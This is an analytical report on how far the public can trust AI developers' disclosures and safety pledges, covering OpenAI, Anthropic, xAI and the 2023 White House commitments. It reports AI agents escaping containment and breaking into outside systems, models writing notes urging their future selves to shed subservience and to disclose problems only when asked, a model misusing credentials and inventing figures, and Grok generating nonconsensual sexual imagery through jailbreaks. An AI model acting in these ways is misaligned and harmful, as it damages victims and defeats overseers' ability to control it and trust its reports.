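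Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had failed to obtain Facebook's research on teenagers in 2021, wrote on 9 September to ask for a description of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation (Blumenthal, 2026). He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked when OpenAI's safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September. By then the Medicare breach, which fell within his request, had become public.

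Casar and Blumenthal both believed what OpenAI said against its own interest, but doubted that its account was complete. Casar repeated the investigators' finding that about 1,200 agents had coordinated and some 700 had joined the attack. He also accepted OpenAI's dates for the missed warnings and used them to argue that the problem had begun well before July. Blumenthal relied on OpenAI's admission that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, and asked why the company had released it.

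That is a sensible way to read a company with a poor record. A developer gains little by inventing an embarrassing failure, so an admission is credible even from a developer nobody trusts. A statement that there is nothing more to tell is weak evidence, because a developer could easily make it whether or not it was true. But both legislators also had political reasons to be dissatisfied, and might have judged a fuller reply insufficient too. Casar had been pressing for stricter regulation, and Blumenthal used his letter to promote his own bill for mandatory audits.

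Representative Pat Ryan of New York had joined Casar in asking OpenAI about similar incidents. After the wiki story, he complained that OpenAI had refused to answer, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November, which they did. Unlike the letters, a hearing could compel answers under oath.

### Rules for reporting misbehaviour

OpenAI responded to the wiki story mainly by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models pursue unintended aims. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

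OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, a model in training left notes on 27 occasions telling its future self to feel no obligation to be subservient. In another, a model wrote notes advising itself to be open about problems "only if asked". In a third, a model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures, then made the figures up when it couldn't find them. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the first two cases, which came from OpenAI's internal records of the models' reasoning, so publishing them is better evidence of candour than the admission about Hugging Face.

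The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still decide that a case does not belong in it. The reports also give counts without totals, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether later models behave better. Readers can't tell, for example, whether 27 occurrences came from a thousand training runs or a hundred million. For the notes about concealment, OpenAI wrote only that they appeared "many" times.

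The Medicare breach was not among the six cases, though OpenAI had told Services Australia about it six days earlier. OpenAI had a good reason to wait, because the agency had confirmed the flaw only on 15 September and publicity could have drawn attackers to it. The tabled documents also show that Australian officials worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready. A framework could handle such cases by having the company publish the number of incidents it is withholding and the date it found each one. Readers would then know that the list was incomplete, and could later check how long the company had waited.

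Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of breaking California's safety law, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these events. OpenAI had called for a stronger California law in August. Such support commits a company to little until a bill passes, and is hard to believe fully when the company is withholding the kind of incident that a stronger law might make it report. OpenAI could have made its call more persuasive by following the stricter rules immediately.

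### Whether fuller disclosure helped

OpenAI's critics drew much of their material from disclosures. The attorneys general quoted its July announcement back to it, and Casar based his second letter largely on the August reports. The Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by their AI systems, but that OpenAI had the most incidents of concern. A high count can mean that a company's models misbehave more often, that the company looks harder for incidents, or that it reports more of those it finds. If the public treats every disclosed incident as proof of worse conduct, other developers will learn to disclose less.

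Even so, the most damaging stories, Reuters' account of the wiki and the Australian complaints, were about what OpenAI had known but not disclosed. If OpenAI had described the wiki on 26 August, it would have been a minor addition to a report that already contained much worse.

A rough calculation shows why disclosing an incident after the press has exposed it restores so little trust. Suppose a listener thinks that 500 of 1,000 companies are candid and 500 are guarded. A candid company might fail to mention an incident like the wiki 20% of the time, perhaps because it seemed trivial, and a guarded company 90% of the time. That means 100 candid and 450 guarded companies would stay silent. When the press reveals an incident that a company didn't mention, the chance that the company is candid therefore falls from 50% to 18%.

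The company then publishes several embarrassing cases that nobody else had found. If 80% of candid companies and 30% of guarded ones would do that, 80 candid and 135 guarded companies remain, and the chance that the company is candid recovers to 37%. But a public embarrassment may push most companies to publish something. If 70% of guarded companies would do so, the chance recovers only to 20%.

OpenAI falls somewhere between these cases. It promised the framework in response to the wiki story, so its decision to publish is less informative. The reports' content is better evidence, because OpenAI could have kept its promise with milder examples. By late September OpenAI said it had also slowed some development, a sacrifice that would make its safety claims more believable if outsiders could confirm it.

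Further disclosures can raise OpenAI's credibility mainly when later checks support them. Its claim to have reported the serious incidents becomes easier to believe each time outside researchers search the web for traces of its agents and find only incidents it has already reported. In September, however, researchers kept finding incidents that OpenAI had not reported.

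## Anthropic: revised pledges at a company known for safety

OpenAI's critics mostly complained about what it had left out, whereas Anthropic was criticized in February 2026 for openly withdrawing a promise to stop work if its safeguards fell behind. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. This history had given Anthropic an unusually good reputation for safety, which the withdrawal put at risk.

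### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required stricter ones as models became more capable. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company cannot put the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

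Version 3.0 replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the main changes when it announced the new version.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, whatever its rivals do | No commitment to pause alone |
| The strictest safeguards | Required of Anthropic, though largely undefined | Recommended to the whole industry |
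| Anthropic's own plans | Conditions for training and release | Public goals that it grades itself on |
| Reports on overall risk | One forerunner, in May 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic said the old thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

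The company says it could have kept the old structure and defined the top levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. That counts in its favour, because looser definitions would have kept its record unbroken on paper and attracted less criticism.

But the difficulty of building safeguards does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, because a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop training, which is what the pause was for. Anthropic also writes that it expected from the start to struggle with the later levels on its own, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. When that help did not come, it was no longer willing to promise to stop while its rivals continued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company has far more influence on other companies if its models are among the best.

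### Whether open revision preserved belief

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. If he is right, Anthropic's revision also harmed the credibility of companies that had not changed their own commitments.

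Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, had less confidence in Anthropic's safety claims to begin with. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

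Nathan Calvin, who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, objected to the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment and to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. Calvin says the compliance framework contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. If the law binds Anthropic only to that framework, the company can weaken its better-known policy without legal risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility in both documents.

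The February change was a revision, not a breach, because Anthropic announced it, gave reasons and, by its own account, acted before any model had reached the higher levels. OpenAI explained its reading of an ambiguous rule only when it released the model concerned. But Anthropic's openness does little to make its later promises more credible, because someone predicting whether it will delay a model when a rival is about to release one learns much the same from an open withdrawal as from a secret breach.

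The wider public seems not to have punished the company, which did well in the Harris reputation poll three months after the change. But probably few Americans had heard of the policy, so the poll shows little about how people react when they know a company has withdrawn a promise.

Frequent changes can also make a published promise less useful. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May 2026, making four in just over three months. It provides marked-up comparisons for those three, so anyone can see what changed, but readers who rely on a particular sentence have to keep checking that it is still there.

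### The disputed promise about the frontier

Critics also accuse Anthropic's leaders of privately promising not to advance the frontier of AI ability, then advancing it without announcing a change. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had such a policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalled a similar conversation in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which also invested early in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression.

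Anthropic's written position was looser, and a company could follow it while still releasing the best model on the market. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It also said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had put safety research ahead of releasing it.

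In 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence" and outperformed competitors' models on many tests. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistencies at AI companies by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts this with a promise that Anthropic would "not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities". This wording is firmer than Anthropic's own in 2023.

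Some employees told a critic that avoiding the frontier had been at most a strategic priority, never an explicit commitment. Amodei's public reply to Calvin in October 2026 did not address the old conversations, at least in his main argument. He wrote that Anthropic had tried for years to raise the industry's standards by example, and that "one lesson I've learned repeatedly" was that this worked much better from the frontier. Perhaps he believed something else in 2022 and changed his mind. Calvin also criticised a more recent comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is close to the opposite of what Gwern remembers. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better.

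All three listeners are less likely to have misheard than one alone, though each could have read too much into a vague and pleasing answer. The broken promise remains an allegation. Outsiders can compare two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they can't establish what Amodei said in those conversations or how firmly he meant it. An investor who relied on a private assurance also got no announcement that it no longer held.

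### The pirated books

A court has ruled against Anthropic on one matter unrelated to AI safety. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that copyright law's "fair use" exception did not cover the company's downloading of more than seven million books from pirate sites for a permanent library. He also held that the exception did cover training Claude on books and scanning printed books the company had bought. In September 2025, before a jury could decide on damages, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

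The judge wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to avoid the trouble. The downloads were therefore deliberate, which makes them closer to an integrity failure than a competence failure. However, the ruling did not concern false statements. As evidence that a company would misreport a safety test, taking books without paying is much weaker than making up data, the offence in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues.

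The case is more relevant to Anthropic's promises, because the company, when young and in a hurry, ignored a rule that would have taken time and money to follow. Keeping a promise to delay a profitable model would also mean losing time and money. But the downloads took place in 2021 and 2022, and other developers have faced similar accusations, so the case gives little reason to trust Anthropic less than its rivals.

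### Break-ins during security tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular.

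| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
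| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, tried to notify the organisations on 27 July and told the public three days later. OpenAI took far longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions before it told them. Anthropic also gave the total number of test runs it reviewed, while OpenAI's misbehaviour reports in September gave no total. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in.

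This is fairly good evidence of candour, though OpenAI's announcement had prompted the search, and other developers could expect questions about their own tests. It is poor evidence of competence, because the earliest incidents dated from April and Anthropic acknowledged it could have found the problem sooner by checking the internet connections and monitoring the tests as they ran.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents is less convincing than its account of what happened. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. According to Calvin, the company also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that position. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration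 explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company's system. Readers know about that behaviour only because Anthropic described it, so they can believe its account and still reject its interpretation.

Representative Greg Casar was as dissatisfied with Anthropic as he was with OpenAI. On 2 September he called its answers to his August letter "insufficient", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He complained that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. In particular, he wanted to know:

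- how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container;
- whether the company had told the government, the affected parties or the public;
- which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, not everyday internal use, so it could not resolve the first question. The company had promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the package attack, but said it could not yet publish others without exposing the victims.

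He also told both companies, in identical words, that their "unwillingness" to provide information was "deeply concerning". Anthropic had found its incidents itself and disclosed them within a week, but he gave it no visible credit in his letter for its speed. One legislator's letter can't show how officials in general reacted. But if officials treat companies the same whether they disclose promptly or slowly, companies have less reason to be prompt.

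### METR's agreement on different grounds

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that claim for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

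The grounds matter because they determine how long the conclusion will remain true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one, and to get past the safeguards. The overall risk is then

risk = m × k × s,

where m is the chance that the model is misaligned, k the chance that a misaligned model is capable enough, and s the chance that the safeguards then fail. A developer puts m at 5% and s at 20%. A sceptical reviewer puts them at 50% and 80%. Both agree on k.

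| Chance that the model is capable enough | Developer's estimate of the risk | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 8% |

With the weaker model, the developer and the reviewer both estimate the risk of catastrophe at below one in a thousand, so both can call it low. With the stronger model, the developer still puts the risk at only one in 500, while the reviewer puts it at about one in 12. The reviewer's agreement about the weaker model therefore does not support the same assurance about the stronger one.

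The example also shows how a listener can accept a claim from a company they distrust. A conclusion based on training and internal monitoring depends heavily on the developer's word, but one based on a model's limited abilities depends on it less, because outsiders can measure many of a released model's abilities themselves. Those measurements are imperfect, since a model might hide what it can do, and Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its own analysis.

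Readers of METR's review still had to trust Anthropic to some extent. The reviewers had only the company's internal report, so they largely accepted its facts and disputed the conclusions drawn from them. Even this limited review was useful, because readers of the original report would have learned that the risk was low but not that the case for the safeguards was so weak.

Some critics doubt that METR can be independent of Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges added that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei had promised, in an essay on slowing AI development, to give outside evaluators the kind of access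 employees have. METR's blunt review a month later suggests that its ties did not stop it from criticising Anthropic. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic had a veto over the review.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Their main objection is that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first.

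*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the organisers' supporting charges: that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Thomas Wolf, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

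The signers disagree about almost everything else, which makes a shared agenda less likely. Max Tegmark, who leads a group concerned with AI's dangers, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. But they may have signed for opposite reasons, since the complaint that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" could appeal both to people who want stricter rules and to people who want hardly any. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company. And few signers are likely to have seen the internal evidence that METR saw, so the number of signers adds little to what outsiders know about any particular model.

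The signers' charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges is also inaccurate for the February revision, because Anthropic announced that change and published its reasons. "Quietly" fits some earlier edits better. Critics say that version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, reduced the protection against insiders required at a level of safeguards that Anthropic first activated that same month.

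People who knew the company better were already critical of it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

Anthropic answered such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get developers to compete on safety, and that it remained "true to our vision". Amodei had given a more substantial defence in his October reply to Calvin, where he listed things that Anthropic had done at a commercial cost: supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, applying strict filters to biological questions, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the cost was substantial, but thought that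 other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

These are costly signals, which a company that used safety only as branding would have had less reason to send. They make it more believable that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but they can't show that it would give up its place at the frontier, which the old pledge to pause might have required.

At the listing, Amodei made a promise much like the one Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier. He said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This promise depends on Anthropic's own confidence, whereas the 2023 policy had at least set thresholds that outsiders could use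 to judge the company.

Legal experts told NPR that the listing would make such a promise harder to keep. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, giving people without a large stake in the company some power over its decisions. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support it. Each founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

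## xAI: repeated assurances that Grok had been fixed

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok, a chatbot and image generator available on Musk's social network X, in a separate app and on Grok.com. The public could therefore test xAI's claims about safeguards, whereas few people outside Anthropic could judge Anthropic's. From early 2025, Grok repeatedly misbehaved in public, and each time xAI or X announced a remedy.

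### Prompt changes and an apology

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing text that steers its answers, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers round the clock.

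Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and said that an update to code separate from the underlying model had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts for 16 hours. This time xAI did not blame an unauthorised change, so the review it promised in May might not have prevented the failure, but round-the-clock monitoring should at least have shortened it.

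Outsiders could not check who had changed the prompts or why. They can read the published prompts and see when the wording changes, but they have to trust xAI not to give Grok other instructions.

xAI was also late with its safety framework. Like other developers, it had promised one by February 2025, but it published only a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months. The date passed, as the Midas Project pointed out, and xAI published the final version in August. It set some unusually precise limits. For example, xAI would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Outsiders can run much of that test themselves, but the limit is so lenient that passing it is weak evidence of honesty. The framework also concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so it did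 little to prevent Grok's next failure.

### Undressing real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users made at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample, so the true figure could be lower.

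Cress and McMahon (2026) report in the BBC's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* that at the start of January X warned people who asked Grok for illegal content. X then limited image editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, arguing that this would help hold abusers accountable. Payment records may help trace abusers, but they don't stop Grok from making the images.

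On 14 January X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including those who paid. X would also block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* pointed out that the editing restriction applied specifically to the @Grok account, which people use by tagging it in a post. A reader could easily have taken the wording as a promise about Grok everywhere.

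### What happened when people tried again

That evening, reporters from The Verge used a free account on the Grok app to make revealing images of a person in a bikini, according to techyes' copy of their article, *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). Musk blamed "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. A Verge reporter later tested Grok with photographs of himself to avoid harming anyone else. Grok undressed him in the app, on X and on its website, which didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

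These attempts showed that Grok's safeguards could fail, but not how often they did. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts after X's announcement. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

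The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be chance. The reporters also wrote the prompts as abuse scenarios, so neither figure estimates how Grok behaved in ordinary use. A more useful finding is that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which shows that the safeguard was feasible. "Adversarial hacking" does not explain the results either, since the reporters openly told Grok that their subjects did not consent.

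Some restrictions did work. According to dev.ua's *Despite Mask’s promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, Grok began censoring its responses to requests such as "put her in a bikini" and no longer generated full nudity. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters' questions with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies" instead of citing this partial progress in its defense.

WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok.com in June and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent. The images were undated, so some may have been older than the January restrictions, though people had shared a few on X only days before. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that in July, researchers at the security company Mindgard still got sexual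 and violent images from Grok with a simple prompt.

### Why xAI's reputation mattered less

An admirer of Musk and a critic could both type a request and see what Grok produced, so neither had to judge xAI's honesty to check whether Grok had been fixed. This resembles the earlier example of the auditor, except that this check takes almost no effort and the company can't control it.

A claim that Grok has been fixed is easier to refute than to confirm. If Grok fails to refuse a share f of requests, the chance that it refuses all of n independent requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table shows how many attempts a tester needs at different failure rates.

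| Share of requests on which the safeguard fails | Attempts for a better than even chance of seeing a failure | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

Grok failed on most of Reuters' prompts, so a reporter could expose the problem in minutes. If xAI had reduced failures to one in 1,000, a reporter who tried 14 times would almost certainly have seen none and could not have told the safeguard from a perfect one. A popular service receives millions of requests, so even that failure rate would let through thousands of images.

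The most serious claim was harder to test. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". In many countries, reporters could not lawfully check this by asking Grok for such images, because making them is a crime. Outside researchers could examine only the images that users had posted, not those made privately.

### How regulators treated X's assurances

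Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated), its researchers then examined Grok on X in February and March, using accounts Ofcom managed. Ofcom also demanded information from X, and it can fine companies that give inaccurate or incomplete answers. It could therefore test Grok's output directly and use the threat of fines to deter X from making false statements about what only X could see.

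On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom was investigating X, so it could not settle whether xAI had fixed the separate app on which reporters had easily made images. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was running a parallel investigation, according to MLex's *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok*.

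Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, describes one repair that the regulator accepted. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography without proving the user's age, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its systems immediately, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding. Nine months into its investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on illegal content, including intimate images made without consent.

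X had also promised Ofcom in May to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly and to supply performance data every quarter. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X met the targets in its first report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled the content. X could keep this promise without solving the problem, because a fast review can still end in the wrong decision.

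The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). IT-Online reported that the Commission could impose interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments". The investigation was still pending in early December.

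European law already required X to assess such risks every year. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and that in one it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's images contradicted that assurance, but the omission of Grok is just as serious, because a company that decides which products its risk report covers can leave out the one most likely to cause harm.

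The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for its blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a legal warning letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

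Journalists could show in an evening that Grok's safeguards had failed, but regulators have to prove a breach of a legal duty and give the company a chance to respond, which takes much longer. Temporary measures don't necessarily help. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) writes for Ofcom that an interim court order to disrupt a service requires about as much evidence as a full one. He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require urgent action. With that power, Ofcom could have ordered X to switch off image editing until Ofcom's own researchers had tested the repair.

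### The European ban on nudification

On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems that companies sell either for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

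Under this rule, a developer can't rely on announcing that it has fixed the problem, because a regulator can ask whether its safeguards are reasonable. Tests like Reuters' would help answer that, especially if rival systems refuse requests that the developer's system accepts. But the ban covers pictures of "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so many of the bikini pictures that X promised in January to prevent would probably fall outside it.

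Enforcement may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it had yet to enforce its existing rules against X.

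## Industry-wide pledges and the 2026 call for a slowdown

xAI had only a draft safety framework by February 2025, the deadline that it and 15 other companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul. Joint pledges of this kind let outsiders compare companies that made the same promise. But every signatory has to accept the wording, so the promises tend to be vague.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

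In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

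In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which used the commitments' own words. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own material, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers each made all 480 judgements independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

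The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

| What a company had to document | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What its models can do | 16 |
| Uses for which its models are inappropriate | 15 |
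| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Testing for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| A programme for detecting insider threats | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which also helps to sell the models. Far fewer documented work that customers seldom see.

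These scores measure public disclosure, not candour. A company gets no points for guarding its weights well if it doesn't say so, and it can earn points for a policy that it later ignores. OpenAI ranked first for a period that included its restrictive exit agreements. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, and a New Mexico jury later found that it had misled the public about its platforms' safety.

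Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a full account of a company's security could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

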